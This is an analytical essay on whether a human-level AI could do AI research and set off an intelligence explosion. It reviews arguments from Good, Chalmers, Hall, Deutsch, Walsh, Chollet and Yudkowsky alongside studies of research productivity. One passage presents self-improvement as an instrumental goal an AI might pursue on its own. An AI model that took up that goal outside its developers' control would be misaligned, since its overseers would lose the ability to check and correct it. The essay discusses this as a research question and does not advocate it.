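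The parody is also a problem for the argument from parity. Ordinary teachers have trained other ordinary teachers for centuries, which is the kind of parity the argument relies on, and no intelligence explosion has followed. A defender of Good can answer that an AI designer can change the machine, whereas a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. This difference removes only one obstacle, and it doesn't establish that a 10% better designer produces a 10% better design.

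Chalmers thinks his case may largely depend on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to a symposium on his article focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad has since criticised the thesis.

### Could any sufficiently capable mind learn AI research?

Most adults can't do AI research, but most have never tried to learn it. If an AI could learn any subject, it could learn to do AI research even if it lacked the skill at first. This argument depends on whether there is a level of ability above which a mind can learn anything, and whether ordinary people are above it.

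Hall calls this hypothetical level "universality", by analogy with the universal computer, which can run any program. A learner at this level could improve itself without limit. He asks separately whether such a level exists and whether humans have reached it.

The evidence against universality was mainly that researchers had tried for half a century to write programs that would keep learning and improving, and the programs had always stalled. The best known were AM and Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Some researchers concluded that the idea was a "bootstrap fallacy". There was also a theoretical reason for doubt. Every learner needs an inductive bias, meaning built-in assumptions that let it generalise from what it has seen. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but narrow what the learner can learn, so a system that learned fast enough to be useful might never be fully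 general.

On the other side, Hall cites Ray Solomonoff's mathematical account of an ideal learner that would find every regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations. The example of science persuades Hall most. An individual scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, but the scientific community seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, he argues, they can build one that emulates the scientific community. He concludes that universality is possible and that science is an example of it.

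But the scientific community is made up of scientists, not average people. Hall recognizes this problem and suggests that the average human mind may be just below universality. He wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 "would simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but that it would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He therefore expects any takeoff to be slower than others have imagined.

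Hall's IQ threshold of 140 is much less well supported than the distinction behind it. He takes the number from a website and supports it by noting that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. That share understates how many people could do the work, since many able people choose other work or never get the education. Hall also acknowledges that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate.

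He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of the field. That prediction now looks wrong, given how much work OpenAI reports giving to agents in its own research organisation. But the idea of human-level AI didn't rule it out. If other skills had advanced first, an AI could have been human-level in most respects and still unable to write a program.

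The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, rejects any threshold between ordinary people and scientists. He thinks people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that a brain can run any program, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory, and people could extend both with whatever technology an AI uses. Some minds might still be inherently unable to grasp certain ideas, but he argues that this could be fixed too. For example, if mathematical insight needed a special part of the brain, a device that sent the same signals could replace that part. Deutsch concludes that humans and AGIs can understand the same range of things.

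Patel raised the 21–24% of American adults who scored in the lowest band of a national literacy survey and couldn't total a bank deposit slip. He asked Deutsch whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that a difficulty this common can't be a hardware fault, and compared these adults to people who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. He agreed that in a different culture they could be in a position to learn about quantum computing. Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8, which is easier to explain if people differ in hardware. Deutsch replied that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat the children might explain it, but he couldn't say which one.

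Hall writes that people like Newton and Einstein are generally thought to have seen things that ordinary people couldn't see however long they took. Deutsch disagrees, holding that ordinary people could have seen them too with enough time, knowledge and motivation. Nobody can test this, because no one lives for thousands of years. But even if Deutsch is right, it doesn't follow that a human-level AI would be able to improve AI, because he sets no limit on how long a person might need to master a subject. A mind that needed 10,000 years to become a good AI researcher would still be universal in Deutsch's sense, but to improve AI it would have to master the subject before human researchers made its contribution unnecessary.

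Hall notes that even with the processing power of the human brain, people take years to grow up and about another decade to become experts, including in AI programming. An AI that thought faster could become an expert sooner, but thinking faster would not shorten the time its experiments took to run.

Memory is a further difficulty. Contributors to a forum discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, object that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. A mind with limited memory can hold only so much of an idea at once, which can limit what it can understand. Paper and computers help but don't solve the problem. One contributor gives the example of working out an enormous calculation in a notebook without ever being able to make sense of the answer. This matters for AI research because research taste requires understanding why a method works, not just following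 the steps correctly.

Deutsch's argument also applies only to what he would call an AGI. The outline of one of his talks, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, includes the claims that AGIs are people and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. A system could match humans on many tasks without being an AGI in this sense, and his argument would then give no reason to think it could learn AI research.

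The premise that all people are universal implies that an ordinary AGI could learn to improve AI, but it also complicates the argument for superintelligence. If the premise is true, the AGI's successors could be enormously faster than people and have far more memory, but they couldn't understand anything that is permanently beyond people, a limit Hall finds heartening.

### How long would parity last?

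Walsh quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as writing that the period in which machines and humans are roughly matched "will likely be brief", and that humans would soon be unable to compete. This could be true even if the AI did no research. If human researchers have been improving AI every year, the work that brings it to human level will probably take it past that level too. Bostrom's prediction would then be correct for the same reason as Chalmers's extension premise. A short period of parity is therefore weak evidence that a human-level AI could improve AI.

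If AI's abilities stay uneven, they may not all reach human level in the same period, and AI might surpass humans at AI research long before or long after it surpasses them at most other work.

In a 2012 passage that Vinding quotes, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described what could happen after AI becomes better than humans at AI design. Self-improvement would be an instrumental goal for such a system, meaning that it would help the system achieve its other goals. The system might therefore improve itself, and each improvement would also improve "the intelligence that does the improving". This is a reasonable account of how a feedback loop could start, but it begins with an AI that is already better than humans at AI research. It gives no reason to expect an AI that merely matches humans in general to be that good.

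"Better than human" has the same ambiguity as the argument from parity. It could mean that an AI designs AI better than one good researcher, which would make it a valuable addition to a laboratory, or better than the whole field, with all its people and tools, in which case it could replace the field.

Vinding thinks that Muehlhauser and Salamon exaggerate how new their feedback loop would be. Companies already use their latest technology to build the next generation, and Naam's examples, Intel and Google, kept improving themselves while their percentage growth slowed. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on improving software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. These are good reasons to doubt that the loop must run away. But Intel is an imperfect comparison, because better chips only give its engineers better tools, while in Muehlhauser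 and Salamon's loop the designer itself improves.

Some recent writers define the condition by the ability to do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers future systems that could do all of AI development on their own, from forming research questions and designing experiments to testing and refining new AI systems. This condition is much clearer than "human-level AI", but like the "Recursive AI" of Hendrycks and colleagues, it includes AI research skill by definition.

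### Is human level a tipping point?

Walsh's "anthropocentric" objection is that human intelligence is just one region of a spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice, and he sees no reason why runaway growth should begin there. Copernicus showed that the universe doesn't revolve around the Earth, and Darwin showed that humans differ little from apes. Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence isn't special either. He accepts that there may be a tipping point, but thinks it would be a coincidence if it were at the human level.

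Proponents sometimes answer that humans are special because only they can build things that amplify their own intelligence. Walsh replies that these proponents assume their conclusion by taking for granted that humans are intelligent enough to design an AI that could start a singularity. Humans may not be, and even if they can design a superhuman AI, that AI might not be able to start one.

Like Walsh, Chalmers doubts that human level is a special point on the scale of intelligence, but he uses this to support the opposite side. He finds it implausible that humans are as intelligent as anything can be, or that their ability to create intelligence runs out exactly at their own level, because nothing suggests that evolution stopped at a natural limit. Either claim could be used to resist his extension premise. Walsh and Chalmers can both be right, because if human level is an arbitrary point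 on the scale, AI is unlikely to stop or start accelerating there.

The level of the people who currently do AI research is a less arbitrary threshold than Walsh suggests. An AI that reaches it can replace some of them, and an AI that passes it can do work that they couldn't. This gives a reason to expect a change at that point, though it doesn't make a singularity certain. The reason doesn't depend on humans having a special place in nature, and it doesn't apply to the level of the median adult.

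Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, gives a different reason to treat human-level intelligence as special. He says that the experts who do so rely on the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute the same functions as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. On this view, human-level intelligence is equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which has remarkable powers. He notes that people still debate whether the thesis can be proved.

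This reply proves too little. An ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory is also equivalent to a universal machine, but it can't improve AI unless somebody gives it a program that does. The Church-Turing thesis is about which functions a machine could compute with the right instructions, and AI research consists largely of finding those instructions. Hall avoids this mistake by keeping his idea of universal learning separate from universal computation.

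Yampolskiy is more cautious in an earlier passage that he quotes in the same paper. He writes that nobody knows the minimum intelligence that recursive self-improvement requires, and suggests that it would be about human level but doesn't rule out a lower level. He also gives a reason why human level might be too low. Human programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. An AI would have an easier start, because people wrote the code that trained it, and it could change a copy of that code and run the result.

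## The case that human-level breadth can leave out AI research

Some people who confidently expect an intelligence explosion accept that an AI could be general and still be of no use to an AI laboratory. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) defend Good's prediction against a list of possible bottlenecks, on the condition that the AGI is smart enough to understand its own design. They think a system that only just qualified as an AGI, such as a "general household factotum", might not meet that condition.

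### The household factotum

An AI servant that could cook, shop, answer letters and help with homework would have a wider range of skills than many specialists. Loosemore and Goertzel think it might still be unable to work in an AGI laboratory, since perhaps not all humans can think analytically and imaginatively about the design of intelligent systems. If it couldn't, they expect "growth as usual", because the depth and speed of human thought would still limit how fast AI improved.

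They avoid this problem by reserving the name AGI for a more capable system. Their argument needs a "self-understanding, human-level AGI", which they shorten to "the first real AGI" or "the first AGI". In their view, a proper AGI has to compete with the best that human intellect can achieve. The explosion begins when a sufficiently well-qualified AGI is put to work at a laboratory, and they deliberately leave aside whether anyone can build one.

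Loosemore and Goertzel state the condition openly, but their short name, "the first AGI", is easy to misread. A household robot could be the first AGI in the ordinary sense many years before the first AGI in theirs. In the abstract of the 2012 book version, they drop the condition and say the explosion follows from "roughly human-level general intelligence", which the household robot has.

"Growth as usual" is also slightly too pessimistic. Elsewhere in the essay they argue that useful AGI would attract money for practical applications, which would indirectly help core research. A good household robot would attract money too, so AI researchers would probably have larger budgets, even if people still had to do all the research.

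The futurist Peter Bishop, who replied to Loosemore and Goertzel in the same book, doubted that even a more capable AGI would have to understand its own design. People might build an AGI without knowing how it worked, especially if it were a neural network, and the AGI might not know either. Researchers often can't explain why today's neural networks give particular answers, but they improve them by changing the training and measuring the result. An AI could do the same without understanding itself any better than its makers do. Loosemore and Goertzel's condition may therefore be too strict, and Bishop's objection is no reason to think that an AGI would be bad at AI research.

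### Doing a task and improving at it

Walsh's "meta-intelligence" argument gives a more general reason why a capable AI might be unable to improve AI. He thinks the idea of a singularity confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. An AI that uses machine learning to get better at understanding text or proving mathematical identities can't necessarily improve the learning algorithm itself. Learning algorithms also tend to reach a ceiling on a given task, after which further adjustments make no difference.

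His first example is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. By 2016 it had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, but a network that was better at recognising speech did nothing to improve deep learning itself, which people improved with a lot of effort.

Walsh's second example is people, who find it much easier to get better at one task than at learning in general. IQ tests are rescaled to keep the average the same. Without the rescaling, scores would have risen over the past century (the "Flynn effect"), but only slowly. Raising your own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago.

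The deep learning example is weak evidence about AGI. A speech recogniser could never have improved deep learning, however well it recognised speech, because it can't write code or design an experiment. A much broader AI might be able to do both, and improving a learning algorithm would be one more task for it. Walsh is right that an AI can be good at many tasks without being good at this one, but nothing about this task makes it impossible in principle for a system that performs tasks.

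The IQ example may even support the other side. People are bad at improving their own brains because they can't edit them. AI researchers' brains have hardly changed since 2019, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the researchers have made their algorithms far more efficient in that time. An AI working on its successor would be in the position of those researchers, not of a person trying to raise their own IQ.

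Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans in all domains, including AI research, and could improve its successor up to whatever limits theory and physics impose. He concedes that nobody knows whether such improvement is possible, and calls this probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion. But his answer only covers superintelligence, so Walsh's distinction still applies to an AI that merely matches people at most tasks.

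### Unequal output among researchers

If research skill came automatically with general ability, an AI with enough general ability would have it. Studies of people give some evidence about whether the two go together, though they were designed to answer other questions.

Scientists differ enormously in how much they publish. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors who publish n papers falls roughly in proportion to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two and one with ten. Shockley (1957) reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* that some researchers publish at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they talk or run a mile.

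One explanation is that research requires many things to go right. Montroll and Shlesinger (1982), in *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails*, develop this idea from Shockley's paper. Suppose a project succeeds only if the researcher completes k independent steps, with probabilities p₁ to pₖ. The chance of success is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

The logarithm of P is a sum of k terms, and a sum of many independent terms tends to follow a bell curve. P therefore tends to follow a log-normal distribution, in which most people have low values and a few have very high ones. Small advantages at each step multiply, so a researcher who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of eight steps is about 26 times as productive (1.5⁸ ≈ 26).

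The exact shape of the distribution is uncertain. Zener (1970) also multiplied factors together but gave each an upper limit, and argued that the publication rates of 1,539 clinical chemists fitted this version and not the log-normal one. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), an informal review by a careers advice organisation, warns that log-normal distributions are hard to distinguish statistically from power laws such as Lotka's.

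The multiplication matters more than the exact curve because an AI's abilities can be uneven. An AI might be twice as good as a human researcher at seven of the eight steps but only a hundredth as good at the last, which might be choosing the problem. Its average across the steps would be 1.75 times the human's, but its productivity would be only 2⁷/100, or about 1.3 times the human's. If it couldn't do the last step at all, it would achieve nothing alone. A person could do that step for it, but the AI would then depend on people to make progress.

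Publication counts are a poor measure of skill, since funding, reputation and helpful co-authors also raise them. Shockley's interpretation warrants extra caution because he later promoted eugenics, and the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* traces those views to this paper. The samples also include only people who already publish, so they show how much researchers differ from one another but not why most people never become researchers.

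### Does research skill follow general ability?

Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.19 between directly measured cognitive ability and creative achievement in science, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ability therefore accounts statistically for less than 4% of the variation in achievement (the square of the correlation). Wai and Brown still regard such correlations as moderate to large for research on individual differences. The true correlation is probably higher, because most of the studies used a questionnaire in which people reported their own achievements, and measurement error weakens correlations.

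A correlation also shrinks when the people in a sample have similar ability. Suppose the correlation between ability and research success were 0.5 in the whole population, but ability varied only a third as much among researchers because universities had turned away most applicants of lower ability. The correlation among researchers would then be about 0.19. So a weak correlation among researchers doesn't show that a person of average ability could do their job.

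Wai and Brown find little support for a threshold above which extra ability stops helping. Several large studies found no threshold, and the studies that did find one tended to be small and disagreed about where it was. A steadily rising benefit would also count somewhat against a sharp dividing line such as Hall's IQ of 140. Wai and Brown do report evidence that people with below-average reasoning ability in childhood rarely go on to major creative achievements, and that many people with high ability don't either.

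Children with exceptional mathematical ability are far more likely than others to get tenure at a major research university, but most don't. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2014) followed up 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at 13. Four decades later they had published 7,572 refereed articles, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. Many of the rest had probably never wanted such a post, and the 2.3% who became top executives at well-known companies can hardly be counted as failures. The study doesn't show how many of the others could not have become researchers and how many chose something else.

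People with even higher ability seem to achieve about as much as students from leading doctoral programmes. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006), in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, compared graduate students with 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% for ability before they were 13. In *Composing Meaningful Lives* (2023), they similarly compared, at age 50, 334 people from the top 0.01% with 525 former top doctoral students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They judged the creativity and occupational stature of the two groups "extraordinary and commensurate". This is good evidence that a childhood test can identify people who will do remarkable things. However, not all of the achievements were in research, and neither group included people of ordinary ability, so the comparison doesn't show whether a mind of average ability could learn to do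 research.

Scientific achievement depends on more than general ability. In the studies that Wai and Brown review, children with higher mathematical than verbal scores were more likely to go on to achievements in science and technology, and spatial reasoning predicted scientific publications and patents. Gifted students who had more scientific and technical opportunities before university later earned more doctorates and published more, even after researchers partly controlled for mathematical ability. These students may have been keener from the start, so the extra opportunities may not explain all of the difference.

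*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) cites a study of Finnish army entrance tests in which being in the top 10% for IQ raised the chance of becoming an inventor by two to three percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1%. That is a large relative increase, but these figures imply that well over 90% of the top tenth never became inventors.

### What the Olympiads add

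In the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students try to solve six problems for up to 42 points. It measures a talent much closer to research than an IQ test does. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced the later careers of all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. Among participants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, as people with a doctorate from one of the top ten mathematics schools.

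So differences in talent still matter among teenagers who are all exceptionally good at mathematics. But only about 22% of the participants earned a doctorate in mathematics. Opportunity matters too, since participants from low-income countries published 34% less than those from high-income countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule can't say how much of this gap comes from worse universities and how much from different training or a preference for better-paid careers.

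Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang found that 58% of 500 top scorers in five science Olympiads held in 2000 had earned a doctorate, compared with about 1% of Americans. Roughly one in 50 gold medallists from the mathematical Olympiad has won a major scientific prize, which is a very high rate, but most have not.

Agarwal and Gaule give one reason why a brilliant Olympiad contestant might not be a brilliant researcher. Olympiad problems have known solutions, which contestants must find quickly, without books or help. Research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses, and its problems may have no solution. A person or a machine can therefore be excellent at solving problems without having research taste.

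In a review titled *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) report that the world's top ten youth chess players and the later top ten adults are nearly 90% different people. Most of the Nobel laureates they examined had performed worse than many of their peers early on. According to Fortune (2026), the analysis drew on 19 studies and 34,000 high achievers, and found that early and peak performance were negatively correlated at the highest adult levels.

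Early ability could still be important, given these results. Even if only one in ten of the best young chess players becomes one of the ten best adults, their chances are vastly better than an ordinary player's. A future Nobel laureate who trailed many peers may still have been well ahead of the average student. But the review shows that rankings of top young performers are a poor guide to who will eventually be best. Using early test results to predict which AI will be the best researcher may be equally risky.

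The studies suggest that people with more general ability are more likely to become good researchers, but that specific talents, training and interest also make a large difference. None of the studies assigned people of ordinary ability to train as researchers, so none can show how many would have succeeded. The studies also cover only humans, in whom general ability and research ability may go together because of how human brains develop and how schools teach. An AI has neither a human brain nor a human education, so the two may not go together in an AI.

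### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that it is a mistake to place AI on a human scale of intelligence at all. They criticise what they call the linear model, which places every intelligent being, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Narrow AI is below humans on this line, AGI is about level with them, and superintelligence is above them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls current chatbots "savant" systems because their abilities are so uneven.

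Their argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
2. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and a being can do well with some and badly with others.
3. No way of sorting these goals and environments into types, and deciding how much each type counts, is uniquely correct.
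4. So any single score for general intelligence is partly arbitrary, and another equally plausible score could rank the same systems differently.

An IQ test doesn't solve the problem. Language models can score above the human average, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel say this obviously doesn't make them human-level AGI. They see no reason to assume that high scores indicate wider abilities in a machine, since at best the scores correlate with such abilities in humans.

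Breadth in an AI would be much weaker evidence of research skill than the same breadth in a person. We know from experience that someone who is excellent at mathematics, programming and writing might well be able to learn AI research. An AI with the same three strengths could have a weakness that hardly any such person would have, such as failing to notice that an experiment had tested the wrong thing.

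The argument counts equally against inferring that an AI can't do research because it makes silly mistakes. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can fool an image classifier. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to the way optical illusions fool people, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. An AI that failed at counting could still have excellent ideas about training algorithms, so the only good way to find out whether it can do AI research is to test it on that.

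They add, much as Walsh did, that exponential growth in intelligence only makes sense relative to some scale for measuring it. A defender of the singularity can instead use Chalmers's narrower version of the proportionality thesis, because a laboratory could measure how quickly its AI systems make useful improvements to training.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's conclusion is compatible with an AI's abilities being correlated. Even if no scale of intelligence is uniquely correct, AI systems that are better at mathematics might nearly always be better at experiments too. They allow for this by saying that a single score loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. How weak they are in AI systems is an empirical question. AI research also overlaps with many of the tasks that make an AI broad, including reading, programming and statistics. A system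 that did all of these at a professional level would have most of what a junior researcher needs, although one missing ability could matter a great deal if abilities multiply as they do in Shockley's model.

### The reply from training and incentives

The best reply to this case is that a developer decides what its AI will practise, whereas no one decides what an entire population will study. A developer that wants its AI to be good at AI research can collect examples of good research, set the AI problems from the field and reward useful results.

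Developers have strong reasons to do this. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that an AGI that understood its own design could improve other software too, which would make it valuable to the software and finance industries. They also expect governments to spend on the scale of the Apollo programme to get the most advanced system before their rivals do. Investment in AGI was weak when they wrote in 2011, but they correctly expected it to grow. Programming is a large part of AI research and customers will pay for it, so a company has a reason to train its AI to program even if it doesn't plan to automate its own laboratory.

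A developer also needs to build only one system that is good at AI research. Loosemore and Goertzel note that human geniuses "have to be rebuilt from scratch every generation", whereas an AGI that became a world expert in some field could be copied. So even if research skill is as rare among AI systems as it is among people, and only one system in a thousand has it, the laboratory can use copies of that one.

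The weakness of this reply is that developers can want a skill without knowing how to produce it, as Lenat's stalled programs showed. Training is easiest when feedback is fast and clear. A computer can check within seconds whether code passes its tests, but finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take months of experiments, and even then a good idea can fail for an unrelated reason. Developers could therefore produce an AI that is excellent at programming long before they produced one with good research taste.

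Another version of the reply is that a human-level learner could be taught AI research. Evidence on gifted students suggests that teaching helps, but those students were far from average. An ordinary learner might take too long to be useful, as might Deutsch's universal explainers. However, an AI need not learn like any particular human. It could need more examples than a person to pick up an idea and still become an expert, because it can practise on far more examples than a person could read in a lifetime.

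Incentives also affect the order in which AI systems acquire skills. The household factotum made sense in 2011 as an example of a minimal AGI because most people find housework easier than programming. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that AI systems still struggle with manual dexterity and with reliably interpreting everyday scenes. AI may well be able to do much of the work in an AI laboratory before it can be trusted to clean a kitchen. It could then be good at AI research before it met a definition of AGI that includes physical or everyday tasks.

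Human-level breadth doesn't entail skill at AI research, and what "humans" in general can do doesn't prove that an AGI would have that skill. But the proportion of adults who can do AI research is a very bad estimate of the probability that an AGI could. Most adults never tried to learn it, whereas the companies most likely to build AGI are AI laboratories, which could use the skill directly. An AGI is most likely to lack it if research taste turns out to be unusually hard to train, or if the developers want the AGI for something else.

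## Analogies with brains, societies, animals and tools

Without an agreed example of AGI to study, people on both sides argue from things they can observe, such as human brains, chimpanzees, game-playing programs and machine tools. Many of these analogies appear in a 2017 exchange between François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. Chollet published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quoted most of its main claims and answered them one by one in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

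### One brain among billions

Chollet compares an AI with a single human brain. Billions of people have lived, and none of them, working alone, has designed an intelligence greater than their own. He thinks civilisation may eventually do so, using books, computers, mathematics and science. In his view, most of our ability to solve problems lies in these external tools, and the brain is only one part of a larger system. He concludes that a superhuman AI would be no more able than a person to design an intelligence greater than its own.

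He adds that if the brain were the decisive part, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems everyone else thought unsolvable and have exceptional control over their surroundings, which he says they don't. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reaction: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?"

Yudkowsky's own, more useful reply is that people are too alike for the gap between Einstein and everyone else to reveal much about what a very different mind could do. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast, and it couldn't have contained much new machinery. If an ability needs ten inherited parts, and half the population has each part, only about one person in 1,000 has all ten (1/2¹⁰). Natural selection can hardly favour a combination that rare, so complex abilities have to be nearly universal in a species.

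This argument works well against Chollet's claim about superhuman AI. It is less useful for an AI that only matches people, because such an AI falls within the human range, where small differences in machinery separate people who can do AI research from those who can't.

Yudkowsky also thinks Chollet's argument needs the premise that no single agent can get much further on any problem than civilisation has by working hard on it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, is a counterexample. Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently, partly because speech is a slow way to share information.

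Kasparov's victory over Deep Blue is weak evidence that one mind could outperform a laboratory. Deep Blue only played chess, and a team of engineers built it using chips from a worldwide industry. Kasparov could hold the whole position in his head, whereas no one person has mastered the chips, data and software behind a modern AI system.

Chollet is probably right that an AI equal to one person, with no tools and no help, couldn't build a better AI, and this is the main weakness of the argument from parity. But no laboratory would use an AI without tools or help. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) observes that people who define or test AGI mostly treat intelligence as a property of individual models. Chollet does this too when he asks what one AI could build. His own account of civilisation suggests asking instead what many AI systems and people could build together.

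The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, accepts that intelligence alone has rarely made individuals influential. But he thinks a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

### Feral children and octopus bodies

Chollet cites feral children as evidence that ability depends on culture. He acknowledges that there is little evidence, but says that children who grow up in the wild from infancy become "effectively animals" and can't acquire language when they return to civilisation. He also imagines putting a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubts that it would survive more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. He infers that nobody can keep making an agent more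 intelligent by improving its brain alone, because its body and surroundings would have to develop too.

Yudkowsky compares the feral children to people who grow up without light. The visual cortex doesn't develop properly without visual input, but this doesn't mean that light carries all the information needed to build it. Human ancestors always had light, so they never needed a visual system that could develop without it. If one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, people might well have evolved one. Likewise, a child's need for culture doesn't show how much of human intelligence comes from culture, or that an engineer couldn't build that part in.

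Yudkowsky replies to the octopus example that people can control machines very unlike their own bodies, including cars and aeroplanes. They could sit at a console and learn to steer an octopus-like robot, even if the part of the brain that controls movement could never adapt to eight arms. They could also use Keras, Chollet's own software, to train a program to move the arms, which Yudkowsky considers the closest parallel to what a seed AI would do.

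Feral children are good evidence that human brains need culture, but an AI trained on an enormous amount of human writing isn't deprived of it. The analogy of a human brain in an octopus's body raises a harder problem, because an AI that has read about experiments but never run one might be just as lost in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that every learner needs some experience, but says this doesn't show whether it needs three days or three decades. In AI research, the time needed depends partly on how long the experiments take.

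### No free lunch

Chollet also uses the "no free lunch" theorems to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. These theorems show that no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. In one version from machine learning, every program that learns to answer yes-or-no questions gets 50% of the unseen answers right, on average over all possible sets of answers.

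For example, suppose a coin has landed heads 1,000 times in a row. Only two possible sequences of 1,001 tosses begin with that run, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so someone who thought every sequence equally likely would still put the chance of another head at 50%. Nobody would bet like that, because a real run of 1,000 heads almost certainly has a cause other than chance.

Yudkowsky bases his reply on this difference between all possible worlds and the one we live in. He gives the example of Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

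P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the probability that the next toss is heads at 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and at about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. It soon does well with any coin that has a fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance. A person is more general still, and would notice if a head followed by two tails kept repeating, while Laplace's rule would only estimate that a third of the tosses were heads. Solomonoff's ideal learner would do better than any person. None of them beats chance on average over all possible sequences, but in a world with patterns some learners can handle many more problems than others.

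Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data have this kind of structure. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of random strings of bits can be shortened by k bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 can be shortened by even 11 bits. Real data sets can usually be shortened by far more.

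The structure also seems similar across very different fields. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The tables looked nothing like photographs, but the networks learned patterns that held for new data. Even untrained language models were more likely to generate simple sequences. This is good evidence against the claim that every problem needs its own kind of learner.

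The argument came back in December 2025, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

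That is a fair point, and the same difficulty arises for Deutsch's universal explainers. But people do AI research, so it is inside the sliver, and the theorems give no reason to think an AI couldn't learn it.

The case for specialisation could also support the other side. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that concentrates on a narrow task can usually improve more than one that also spends computing power on unrelated tasks. If they are right, a laboratory that wants help with research might do best to build a specialist, which could start improving AI before any system matches people across the full range of tasks.

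### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's favourite analogy is with chimpanzees. When Chollet gives a reason why an AI couldn't be far more capable than people, Yudkowsky often asks why the same reason didn't stop people from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. For example, Chollet says that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky replies that this must have been true of human ancestors too, but their brains still improved. No chimpanzee has built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer that no primate could reach the Moon. Yudkowsky concludes that a difference between minds can produce an enormous difference in what they can do, and that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

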